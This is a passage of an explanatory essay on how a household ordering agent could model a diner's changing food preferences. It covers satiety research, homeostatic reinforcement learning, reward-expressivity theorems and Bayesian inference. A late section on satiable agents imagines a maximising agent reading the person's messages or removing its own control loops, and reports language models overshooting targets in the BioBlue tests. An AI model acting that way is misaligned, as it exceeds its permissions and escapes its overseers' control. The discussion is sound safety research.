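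In a second experiment, 24 people ate a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers, and then the researchers offered them an unexpected second course. Those given the other food ate an average of 2,937 kilojoules, while those given the same food again ate 1,394. The two foods contain similar amounts of energy per gram, so the body's need for energy does not explain the difference. People rated their lunch food at 1.06, a mild liking, before eating it and at 0.08, close to indifference, afterwards. This suggests that people stop eating a food when it is no longer pleasant, before it becomes unpleasant.

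The effect spread to similar foods. Eating sausages lowered people's liking for chicken, while their liking for sweet foods tended to rise. Even small differences between foods led people to eat more. In *How sensory properties of foods affect human feeding behavior*, people ate 14 per cent more when they had three shapes of a food than when they had only their favourite shape, and 15 per cent more when cream cheese sandwiches came in three flavours.

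For the household agent, a column that records lunch only as "light" or "heavy" therefore omits useful information, because a heavy lunch of pasta and a heavy lunch of steak could leave the diner equally full but with different feelings about steak. How long the difference lasts is less clear. Rolls and de Waal (1985), in *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety*, found a long-term version of the effect in an Ethiopian refugee camp, where people had grown tired of three foods they had been eating there. Few households eat so monotonously. According to *Savoring Satiety*, attempts to produce the long-term effect by restricting the variety in people's diets have had inconclusive results for weight loss. An agent can be fairly confident that a diner won't want a second steak tonight, but much less confident about tomorrow.

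### Expecting pleasure

Animals don't always expect something to be as good or bad as they remember it, as Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, accompanied by a particular sound, the rat got a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

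After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The rats had never been in that state before and had always found the salt solution disgusting. The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever slid in, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so general excitement cannot explain the change. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

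Every past encounter with the salt lever had been bad, so no average of past encounters could have predicted the rats' approach. They seem to have remembered that the lever signaled saltiness, and its value then depended on the current state of their bodies. The experiment was small, and its main advantage, that the rats had never been sodium-deficient before, also limits how well its results apply to dinner. Sodium deficiency is almost unknown in laboratory animals and modern humans, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes, whereas most people have eaten steak both hungry and full.

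Expectations do not always adjust so quickly. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it in their new state. They think their own rats adjusted faster because they had a distinctive cue in front of them. *Preference vs Aversion*, a teaching page from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, discusses similar findings by the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson. A rat that has learned to work for a food when hungry may keep working for it when full, until it eats the food while full and learns that it is worth less then.

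Dickinson had a comparable experience with watermelon. He ate it for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards and became mildly ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the same stall for more, but his appetite faded when he saw the slices, and when he managed a bite he could not stand it. He had set out expecting to like it as he had before the illness. If he had asked a household agent to fetch more watermelon, his request would have been sincere, but he would not have eaten the melon. People can similarly misjudge how hungry they will be later.

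### Drugs that reduce appetite

Semaglutide and tirzepatide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, imitate gut hormones that reduce appetite, including GLP-1. Trials of these drugs let researchers lower people's appetite for weeks or months and record what they eat.

*Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity* reports a six-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 114 adults to tirzepatide, a placebo or an older drug, liraglutide. In the third week, everyone could eat as much as they liked at a lunch. Intake had fallen by about 525 kilocalories more in the tirzepatide group than in the placebo group. The tirzepatide group also reported less hunger and fewer cravings, but no change in how much they deliberately restricted their eating. An observer who saw only the smaller lunches might have concluded that these people had decided to diet.

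That trial's main result is about how much people ate rather than what they chose, and many other trials have the same limitation. *Nutrition Strategies for Next‐Generation Incretin Therapies* describes a trial in which 117 people with type 2 diabetes took tirzepatide, semaglutide or a placebo and ate from a buffet on four occasions over 28 weeks. At the end, people on tirzepatide ate about 310 kilocalories less at lunch than people on the placebo. The researchers did not evaluate how much of the intake came from fat, protein and carbohydrate, so the result doesn't show whether people with less appetite also chose different foods.

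There is some evidence that appetite-reducing drugs also change which foods people prefer. In trials covered by *A Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Malnutrition and Metabolic Failure*, tirzepatide reduced people's preference for ten of twelve categories of food, particularly fatty and sugary items. *Revisiting food addiction in the era of GLP-1–based obesity pharmacotherapy* cites a twelve-week trial of semaglutide in which people lost weight mostly because they had less appetite, but their preference for high-fat foods also dropped markedly.

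Rats in *Advantage of Semaglutide* ate less overall on the drug but got a larger share of their calories from a diet rich in fat and sugar (91 to 94 per cent, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for untreated rats). The paper notes that most earlier studies found the opposite and suggests that the timing of the measurements may matter. A shift towards lighter food is probably real in people, but less certain than the fall in total intake. Either way, someone who starts one of these drugs may order steak less often for months while eating the same lunches, and an agent that relies on years of earlier orders will then keep overestimating how often they want steak.

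### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin's model, *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, turns bodily need into a reward function. The body has variables to keep near an ideal level, or *set point*, such as temperature, water and glucose. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for eating something is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before eating − drive after eating

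Suppose a single number describes how well fed the diner is, with a set point of 10, and the drive is the squared distance from 10. Steak adds 4 to the level and salad adds 1. A diner at level 4 has a drive of 6², or 36. Steak raises the level to 8, where the drive is 2², or 4, so it earns a reward of 32. Salad raises the level to 5, where the drive is 25, and earns 11. The same calculation at higher levels gives:

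| Level before dinner | Steak | Salad | Eat nothing | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 11 | 0 | steak, salad, nothing |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | salad, then steak and nothing tied |
| 10 | −16 | −1 | 0 | nothing, salad, steak |

One fixed rule produces three rankings. (Without the option of eating nothing there would be only two, since salad beats steak at both level 8 and level 10.)

We can also calculate exactly where the choice changes. If the diner is d units below the set point, a meal of k units gives a reward of d² − (d − k)² = k(2d − k). Steak gives 8d − 16 and salad gives 2d − 1, so steak is better when d is more than 2.5. The diner should therefore order steak below level 7.5, salad between 7.5 and 9.5, and nothing above that. If a light lunch leaves the diner below 7.5 at dinner and a heavy lunch leaves them between 7.5 and 9.5, this rule reproduces all eight dinner choices.

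The model can produce the salad dinners because a large meal can overshoot the set point. Some earlier models made the reward for food proportional to its amount times the deficit. In such a model, steak is worth four times as much as salad at every level below 10, so the diner would never choose salad. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing the two kinds of model by giving slightly hungry animals larger and larger portions. In their model the value of a portion rises at first and then falls, whereas in the proportional models it keeps rising.

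The formula can also include the *taste* for steak. To explain why animals overeat very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant, T, to the food's reward. T does not depend on need, so it represents taste, while the part of the reward that varies with the level represents appetite. Suppose a steak lover has a T of 5 for steak and 0 for salad. At level 8, the reward is now 5 for steak and still 3 for salad, so this diner orders steak where the other diner ordered salad. At level 10, the reward for steak is −11, and even the steak lover turns it down.

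#### Several needs and several meals

With more than one bodily variable, the model combines the deviations into a single drive:

drive = (|deviation 1|ⁿ + |deviation 2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Keramati and Gutkin choose n greater than m and m greater than 1, so one need reduces the value of satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the squared distance used earlier. Suppose the diner at food level 4 is also 6 units short of water. Steak lowers the drive from about 50.9 to 36.2, so its reward is 14.7, less than half its reward without the thirst. An observer who knew about lunch but not about the thirst might conclude that this person does not like steak much.

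A diner also has to plan over several meals, which is where the discount factor γ comes in. Starting from level 4, steak followed by two salads takes the diner to 10, and so do two salads followed by steak. Without discounting, both plans earn 36 in total, because each reward is a difference between two drives and the intermediate drives cancel out. With γ at 0.9, eating steak first earns 35.5 and eating it last earns 32.1. In general, for plans that end at the set point,

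total discounted reward = initial drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where the last total covers the drives after each meal. The initial drive is the same for every plan, so the plan with the most reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its set point, with earlier deviations counting for more. In the household agent's budget example, γ affected how long the agent would wait for a better steak. Here it makes a hungry diner eat the filling dish first.

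Because the model plans ahead, it can also explain why animals prepare for a need that has not yet arisen, which older theories of drive could not. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, a cue came before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Similarly, a person who is not hungry may sensibly eat a large breakfast before a long hike, and an agent that considered only the person's present hunger would serve too little.

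The salt-deprived rats' behavior fits the model if the rats use the lever to predict saltiness and then calculate the reward from their current sodium level. Salt reduces drive in a rat that is short of sodium and increases it in a rat that has enough. A simpler learner that stored one value for each lever would have kept avoiding the salt. Robinson and Berridge prefer a model in which the brain stores a learned value for the cue and the body's current state then adjusts that value. Keramati and Gutkin object that such a model cannot explain the warming response, because the animal's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so there is nothing yet to adjust for.

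### What the model leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is variety. Sausages and cheese on crackers supply similar energy, so a model with one variable for energy predicts that people will eat about the same amount of either as a second course, whichever they ate first. Rolls and colleagues found that people ate twice as much when the second course was the food they had not just eaten. T could fall as a person eats more of a food, but the model has no rule for how fast it should fall or when it should recover.

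People also eat when they don't need to. If a dessert adds 1 to the level and has a T of 3, eating it gives a reward of 2 even at the set point. Keramati and Gutkin show that, with a squared drive, adding T has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2k, here from 10 to 11.5. It is also equivalent to underestimating fullness by the same amount, so someone with a sweet tooth behaves as if they were hungrier than they are. This describes overeating reasonably well, but the modeller adds T to fit the behaviour, and no bodily need explains it.

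Habit is a different problem, because a person may keep ordering a dish after its value to them has changed. According to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, the psychologist Paul Thomas Young showed in the 1950s that animals whose food choices had become habitual might not act on a new preference. A diner who has ordered steak every Friday for ten years may likewise no longer prefer it. The model also has no term for price. An agent could subtract the steak's price from its reward, but it would first need to know how many dollars a unit of drive is worth.

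In the original model, the body also doesn't change between meals. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) that such an agent could reach its set point once and never eat again. In their version, the internal state changes continuously, even when the agent does nothing, so the agent has to keep finding food. A household agent would need something similar to work out how hungry the diner will be at eight o'clock after a light lunch at noon.

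Company is harder to include because Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards that have a corresponding bodily system to regulate. In 2014 they named social rewards and novelty as key challenges. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin review later work in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They cite evidence that the brain's dopamine signals change with the body's internal state in the way the theory suggests, and that the hypothalamus may track social contact much as it tracks physical needs. Researchers have also used the model to train simulated agents and robots. Gutkin helped create the model, and the review is accordingly hopeful about extending it to people's other motives. The model has substantial support for basic needs such as food, water and warmth, but its application to company and money is still largely a proposal.

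The review mentions a suggestion that people set financial goals that work like set points. A diner with a food budget of $100 a week might then feel a drive that grows as spending moves away from that figure. But people can change a budget by deciding to, unlike their blood sugar. Spending less than $100 is also usually welcome, whereas in this model a deviation from the set point in either direction counts as a need.

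## What a reward function can and cannot express

Keramati and Gutkin's model can rank steak above salad at one food level and below it at another because the food level is part of its state. A designer in a hurry might leave the food level out and give the household agent just two numbers, 3 for steak and 1 for salad. A short argument concludes that so simple a specification must fail:

1. People's rankings of the same named options reverse with context.
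2. A reward attached to the options' names gives the same ranking in every context.
3. The context that would repair the reward is hard to list and hard to observe.

If all of this is true, the agent will sometimes order a dish the person does not want that evening, and the designer cannot easily correct it.

There is good evidence that people's rankings reverse. For example, people who had eaten sausages for lunch preferred cheese and crackers to another plate of sausages. Someone who accepts Broome's rule could object that nothing has reversed, because steak for a hungry person and steak for a full one are different options. That would make the person consistent, but the agent's list of dishes still has only one entry for steak. A better objection is that some reversals are noise or mistakes, which the agent should ignore.

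If rewards are assigned to dishes by name, the ranking of the dishes cannot reverse, but the agent's orders can still vary. If the budget allows steak only every other night, an agent with a reward of 3 for steak and 1 for salad will alternate between them, which may suit the person perfectly. But it alternates only because money is limited, and it would order steak every night after a pay rise. More fundamentally, a designer doesn't have to assign rewards by name. In reinforcement learning the reward can depend on the state, so the designer can include whatever context matters.

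The argument therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to supply the missing context. Some of it is easy to supply, since an agent that places the orders already has a record of yesterday's dinner. It has no information about what the person ate at lunch with colleagues or whether they are coming down with a cold, and no designer could write down every such fact in advance. But one or two easy facts may be enough to prevent the worst mistakes.

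### Steak every night

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can order either dish every night. With rewards of 3 for steak and 1 for salad, steak every night is worth

3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

and alternating, starting with steak, is worth

3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 20.5

so the agent serves steak forever. Different numbers would not help. The dish with the larger reward wins every night, and if the rewards are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer alternating to steak forever.

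If steak instead earns 0 when the person also had it the night before, steak every night is worth only 3, all from the first dinner. Alternating never serves steak two nights in a row, so it is still worth about 20.5, and no other policy does better.

The new reward works only because the agent's state now includes yesterday's dinner. Without that information, the agent could not follow a rule such as "salad after steak", even if the designer changed the reward. If it had to order the same dinner every night, it would do best with salad, for a total reward of 10. If it could choose at random, it would do best to order steak with a probability of about 37 per cent each night, for a total of about 13.7. Both totals are below the 20.5 it can get when its state includes yesterday's dinner.

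Alternating steak and salad is best even if a repeated steak has some value, as long as it earns less than about 1.95. If it earns 1.5, the person would enjoy it more than salad tonight, but the agent orders salad so that tomorrow's steak earns the full 3. An observer who assumed that each order was the best dish for that evening would wrongly conclude that the person would enjoy salad more tonight.

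### The reward hypothesis

One extra fact repaired the steak example. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, more generally, that some reward function exists for every goal. His *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly what must be true of a person's preferences for the hypothesis to hold.

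They start from preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions such as a week of menus and orders, and over gambles between histories. Four of their axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: for any two histories or gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
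- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the person has a utility for every history and ranks gambles by their average utility. A reward function then exists, in which the reward for tonight's dinner is the utility of the history that includes it minus the utility of the history before it. But this reward may depend on everything the person has eaten since the record began, and Bowling and colleagues note that a limited agent may be unable to compute it.

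For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It says that putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Their theorem, which they also formalised in the proof checker Lean, is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history has the form

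u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

where r is a Markov reward.

An appetite that depends on yesterday's dinner violates the fifth axiom if the observations leave that dinner out. Let A be one steak dinner and B one salad dinner, with the rewards from the repaired example. On its own, steak earns 3 and salad earns 1, a difference of 2. After a steak dinner, a second steak brings the total to 3 and a salad brings it to 3.9, a difference of −0.9. The factor γ would have to be −0.9 / 2 = −0.45, which the axiom does not allow. Including yesterday's dinner in each observation removes the conflict, because a first steak and a repeated steak are then different events with separate rewards.

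Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a very similar axiom, *memorylessness*, under which the past cannot reverse someone's ranking of two futures that begin in the same state. They think this is reasonable in a world where the current state contains all the information needed to predict what comes next. But a state can be enough for prediction and still leave out something that affects the person's preferences. In the dinner example, the day of the week and the food budget might determine every future menu and price without telling the agent whether the person is tired of steak.

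People can violate the other axioms too. Suppose a household wants to enjoy its dinners as much as possible while spending no more than $20 on average. Fish costs $20 and gives 3 units of enjoyment, and steak costs $30 and gives 5. The household chooses fish, because steak would exceed the budget. Now suppose it eats the dish it chooses only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise eats free leftovers, which give 0 units. Steak then costs $15 and gives 2.5 units on average, while fish costs $10 and gives 1.5, so the household chooses steak. This violates independence, and no single reward function can reproduce both choices. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind.

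They also answer the objection that real people are irrational, arguing that people's behaviour may break the axioms even if the goals behind it do not. This is a fair reply for a designer who can state those goals, but it is less useful for an agent that can learn only from the behaviour.

### A different dish every night

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks, including simple ones, have no suitable Markov reward. This is true whether a designer describes tasks as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions.

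A simple example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose the state records only whether the date is odd or even, and the actions are serving steak and serving salad. The household wants one dish on odd dates and the other on even dates, but does not care which is which. Two policies are acceptable: steak on odd dates and salad on even ones, or the reverse.

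Let steak and salad earn a and b on odd dates, and c and d on even dates. Over two evenings, starting on an odd date, the four policies earn:

| Policy | Two-evening reward |
|---|---|
| Steak, then salad | a + γd |
| Salad, then steak | b + γc |
| Steak both nights | a + γc |
| Salad both nights | b + γd |

The rewards of the two policies that vary the dish add up to a + b + γ(c + d), whatever the numbers are, and so do the rewards of the two that repeat it. A designer can therefore make one of the varied policies, which are the acceptable ones, the best. But the designer cannot make both better than steak every night and salad every night, because the varied pair's total would then have to be higher.

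Replacing the date with yesterday's dinner solves the problem, since the agent can then earn 1 for a change of dish and 0 for a repeat. Other ways of writing goals avoid the problem. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares about a dozen, several of which can express more than Markov rewards can. One is temporal logic, in which a designer can write "never the same dish two nights running" directly.

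Abel and his co-authors' other example of a preference that no reward function can express is less worrying. The designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, as if the household insisted on what the agent would order in a restaurant it will never visit. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, because policies that differ only in that state lead to identical histories.

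To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble tasks that anyone wants done, so these results are weak evidence of how often designers will meet the problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both.

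### Adding history to the state

The usual reply to all these examples is that the designer chose the wrong state. If the state contains the whole history, any reward that depends on history becomes Markov, but the number of states can become enormous. With ten dishes, remembering one dinner takes ten states, three dinners take 1,000, and a week of dinners takes ten million. A household eats about 365 dinners a year, so even without repeats, the agent would need nearly three years to encounter every three-dinner history once. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that history-based rewards are generally reasonable to learn.

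Most of the extra states are unnecessary. If the only rule is that a repeated steak earns nothing, the state needs to record only whether the person had steak yesterday, rather than a year of dinners. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes *reward machines*, a compact way to write such rules. A reward machine has a finite set of nodes and a rule that gives the next node and the reward after each event. The steak example needs two nodes, "steak yesterday" and "no steak yesterday". Steak earns 3 if the current node is "no steak yesterday" and 0 otherwise, and leads to "steak yesterday". Salad earns 1 and leads to "no steak yesterday". If the agent's state includes the current node, the reward is Markov.

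Someone still has to decide which facts about the past to keep in the state. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) merges two histories if they end in the same state and the person would rank every future policy the same way after either. There may still be too many merged states to count. For example, if appetite depends on every past dinner, with older ones mattering a little less, almost every history could leave the person with a slightly different appetite.

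Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, looks for the smallest memory that lets an agent evaluate plans one step at a time. Economists often choose such a memory by hand, such as a person's wealth or a "habit stock" that sums up past consumption. Haskell derives it from the person's preferences. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan of consumption follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step added to both. Haskell proves that, under certain conditions, no smaller memory is sufficient.

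Under further conditions, this memory splits into one part for beliefs and one for tastes. A tough steak last week might make the diner doubt the kitchen, and a good steak yesterday might make them want something else. Either could lead the diner to order salad tonight. But if the household switches to a better restaurant, only the doubts about the kitchen become irrelevant.

The theory assumes that the person's preferences are already known, including preferences between lives with different pasts. One example is whether the person would rather have salad tonight after steak yesterday, or salad tonight after salad yesterday. Nobody faces that choice at dinner, because yesterday's meal is already fixed. An agent that learns from dinner orders alone will therefore lack some of the information that Haskell's method requires.

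A longer memory also does not help with facts the agent never observed. The diner in the restaurant example at the start was equally likely to arrive hungry or full, and preferred steak only when hungry. An agent that knew her appetite each night would earn an average reward of 2.5 a night, or 25 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with no information about her appetite would average 1.5 a night, or 15 in total, whichever dish it ordered.

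The reward could still be correct in the second case. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does and to supply rewards from outside, so the diner could score each dinner by how hungry she had been. But each score would arrive after the order, so the agent would still earn 15 unless the scores or something else helped it predict her appetite.

### Changing the discount or shrinking the reward

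Some researchers have changed how the agent adds up its rewards instead. Pitis lets the discount factor depend on the state and action. From seven axioms for rational planning, he derives a formula in which the utility of taking action a in state s is

U = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected future utility

where Γ, the discount, may differ at every step. It may even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as later rewards eventually count for less.

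Pitis's motivating example is an agent that walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back up. He also assigns values to several routes that involve jumping. None of these values looks irrational, but no fixed discount can reproduce them if the state records only the path. Rewards chosen to fit the agent's best behaviour put two of the three paths in the wrong order.

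With a variable discount Γ, a designer could specify that a very spicy starter halves the enjoyment of everything after it, but not that someone has grown tired of steak. Because Γ is always positive and applies to the whole future, it can shrink the advantage of steak over salad but never reverse it. Pitis's formula also assumes that preferences do not depend on earlier history, which is why he needs the merged states.

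He does show that an ordinary fixed discount is always enough to describe the best policy. For any fixed discount, exactly one reward function gives every action the value it would have if the agent behaved perfectly from then on. But that function may rank imperfect policies in the wrong order. This would not affect an agent that always found the best policy, but an agent that has to settle for a reasonably good one might choose the wrong one.

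Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023), in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, deal more directly with repetition. They start from the observation that a second ice cream rarely tastes as good as the first. In their model, each visit to a state multiplies its later reward by λ, a number between 0 and 1:

reward = λⁿ × r

where r is the reward for the first visit and n is the number of earlier visits. If each dish is a state and λ is 0.5, successive steaks earn 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, while successive salads earn 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

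Most reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which calculates the value of a policy as today's reward plus the discounted value from tomorrow on. Moskovitz and co-authors prove that no such equation works with rewards and values alone when a reward shrinks each time it is collected. Tonight's steak should halve the part of tomorrow's value that comes from steak and leave the part from salad unchanged, but a single number for tomorrow's value doesn't show how much comes from each.

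Their solution is to keep a separate discounted count for each state, in which every repeat counts for λ times as much as the one before. On a steak night, the steak count is 1 + γλ times tomorrow's steak count. On any other night it is γ times tomorrow's. With γ at 0.9, a policy of alternating, starting with steak, has a steak count of about 1.68 and a salad count of about 1.51. Its value is

3 × 1.68 + 1 × 1.51 ≈ 6.55

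compared with about 5.45 for steak every night. The best schedule, at about 6.63, is two steaks followed by salad and steak in turn.

In experiments on small grids, agents that assumed too high a λ stayed too long at rewarding locations, and those that assumed too low a λ left too early. Moskovitz and colleagues usually give the agent the correct λ, reasoning that an animal probably knows how fast it tires of something. This assumption is much less plausible for a household agent, which would have to learn how fast somebody else tires of steak.

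The basic formula also doesn't let the value of steak recover over time. After ten steaks, the next one is worth 3/1,024 whether the person eats it tomorrow or in five years. This fits novelty, or a single meal, better than it fits a person who wants steak again a few days later. A household agent would need to reduce the count as time passes, so it would have to store when the person last ate each dish.

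### A satiable agent

All these methods help an agent represent a person's satiety, but they do not make the agent itself satiable. A *satiable* agent has an objective that it can meet, after which further effort brings no more reward. An agent with a perfect model of appetite would stop ordering steak when the person had had enough, but it would still be maximising the total reward from all future dinners, and it could nearly always make that total slightly larger or more certain. It might fill a second freezer in case of a shortage, or read the person's messages to find out what they had eaten for lunch. An agent could also be satiable without understanding appetite at all. It might order steak every night until its total reward reached 30 and then do nothing, however tired of steak the person was.

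Beren Millidge argues for satiable agents in the essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*. People eat until they have enough energy for their other aims, rather than as much as possible. Millidge thinks objectives like this would be safer for artificial agents, because an agent that can easily meet its objective has much less reason to acquire power to pursue it. The essay's larger claim is that an outside system can adjust a learner's objectives while it runs. Millidge takes as proof the fact that hunger and fullness change what an animal pursues within minutes, without retraining it, and proposes building such control loops around artificial agents.

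The essay also describes an agent that learns separate value functions for several basic rewards and combines them with adjustable weights. Suppose steak has a value of 3 for energy and 0 for freshness, and salad has 1 for energy and 2 for freshness. If a controller sets the weights to 1 for energy and 0 for freshness, steak scores 3 and salad scores 1, so the agent orders steak. If the controller changes the weights to 0.2 and 1, steak scores 0.6 and salad scores 2.2, and the agent immediately switches to salad.

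Combining value functions is exact only when they all assume the same future policy. New weights may call for a different policy, and then the combined values are only a guide to it. Millidge hopes that *linear reinforcement learning*, which Emo Todorov and collaborators developed between 2007 and 2012, will help, because it allows policies themselves to be combined. A commenter on the essay objects that a driver at a junction should turn left or right, not average the two, and suggests choosing one policy at random and sticking to it. Averaging is less of a problem at dinner, where a person can eat half a steak and half a salad.

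Another commenter asks why ordinary reinforcement learning could not work if the state included whether the stomach was empty. Millidge agrees that it could, and concedes in a footnote to the essay that a fixed utility function would need either the body's condition or the whole history. But ordinary reinforcement learning would need experience of each condition, whereas the salt-deprived rats Millidge cites approached the salt lever the first time they needed salt. How they did this is disputed. They may have planned, by imagining the taste and working out its value, in which case their behavior would not be evidence for Millidge's method.

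The comparison with animals is also less reassuring than it looks. Hunger controls most people most of the time, but people can deliberately interfere with it, as patients who take semaglutide do. Millidge acknowledges that many people would probably remove their own control loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure without growing used to it. A capable artificial agent might do the same. The essay describes the evidence that its methods would work in large systems as speculative.

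Ávila Pires and colleagues' *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) includes methods for training agents to keep several running totals near chosen values. The agent's state has to include a "stock", a record of what it has accumulated so far, because otherwise it cannot tell when it has enough. These methods make satiable objectives more practical, but an agent can still take extreme measures to stay near a target. The safety of such an objective depends on how wide the target is and how much the agent gains from being more certain of hitting it.

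Language models allow a different kind of test because a researcher can tell them to keep a quantity within limits. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave this instruction to two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, and random changes then raised or lowered the quantity. The model earned 1 for each unit it consumed, and lost 10 for each unit of deviation whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from the target. Each model had ten trials per task.

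Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control, but with two independent levels, both sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more of one resource and finished 227 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at almost every step and finished nearly 11,000 units too high. Near the end of that trial, each step earned it about 325 from consumption and lost it about 110,000.

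The models also had trouble dividing ten units per step between two goals that had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the same goal from the eleventh step on. Telling the models to keep the goals balanced helped but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to an optimiser running out of control. They also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier answers, but their experiments do not show which is right. They found the failures by reading the logs and do not report how often each kind occurred. Both models were small and from 2024, several generations behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence about what a household agent would do now.

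The *BioBlue* results are also only indirect evidence about Millidge's proposal. The models read their rewards as text and were not trained on them. They had to do the regulating themselves, whereas Millidge would give that job to a separate controller. The trials show that a model can understand a limit at step 40 and still break it at step 90. A household that wants at most two steaks a week would be safer putting the limit in the ordering software than in the agent's instructions.

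## Inferring preferences from a record of dinners

A household can write "at most two steaks a week" into its ordering software, but it would struggle to write down how much more the diner wants steak than salad after a light lunch. An agent can try to estimate that number from past orders. In Bayesian inference, the observer takes four steps:

1. List the candidate utilities and give each a prior probability.
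2. Pick a choice model.
3. Use the choice model to calculate how probable the observed choices would be under each candidate. This probability is called the *likelihood*.
4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Logistic choice can serve as the choice model again. With d for steak's utility minus salad's, its formula is

P(steak) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

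Suppose the observer considers only three values of d and thinks them equally likely. On the first evening the person orders steak:

| d | Prior | Likelihood of steak | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (prefers salad) | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 2 (prefers steak) | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.587 |

The updated belief becomes the prior for the second evening, when the person orders salad. That makes the two outer candidates equally probable again, at 0.23 each, and raises the probability of indifference to 0.54. After all eight dinners, it is 0.94. More data has made the observer more confident, but the conclusion is wrong if the person had a clear preference every evening.

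### Two explanations of eight dinners

The calculation went wrong because Model A, the model it used, allowed only one value of d for all eight evenings. If p is the probability of steak, Model A gives the record of four steaks and four salads a probability of p⁴(1 − p)⁴. This is largest when p is one half and d is zero, and even then it is only 1 in 256, about 0.004.

Model B lets d depend on lunch, with steak 2 ahead when the person is hungry and 2 behind when they are full. Under this model the person chose the dish they preferred on all eight evenings, and each choice had a probability of about 0.881. The whole record has a probability of 0.881⁸, or about 0.36, which is roughly 93 times the highest probability Model A can give it. An observer who had thought the two models equally likely would now be about 99 per cent sure of Model B.

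That overstates the case for Model B, because someone picked its two numbers after seeing the dinners. With differences of 3 instead of 2, the record's probability under Model B would be 0.68, and with differences of 10 it would be almost 1. Model A is a special case of Model B in which the difference is the same after both kinds of lunch, so Model B's best fit can never be worse than Model A's. Adding any other context, including the colour of the tablecloth, also can't make the best fit worse.

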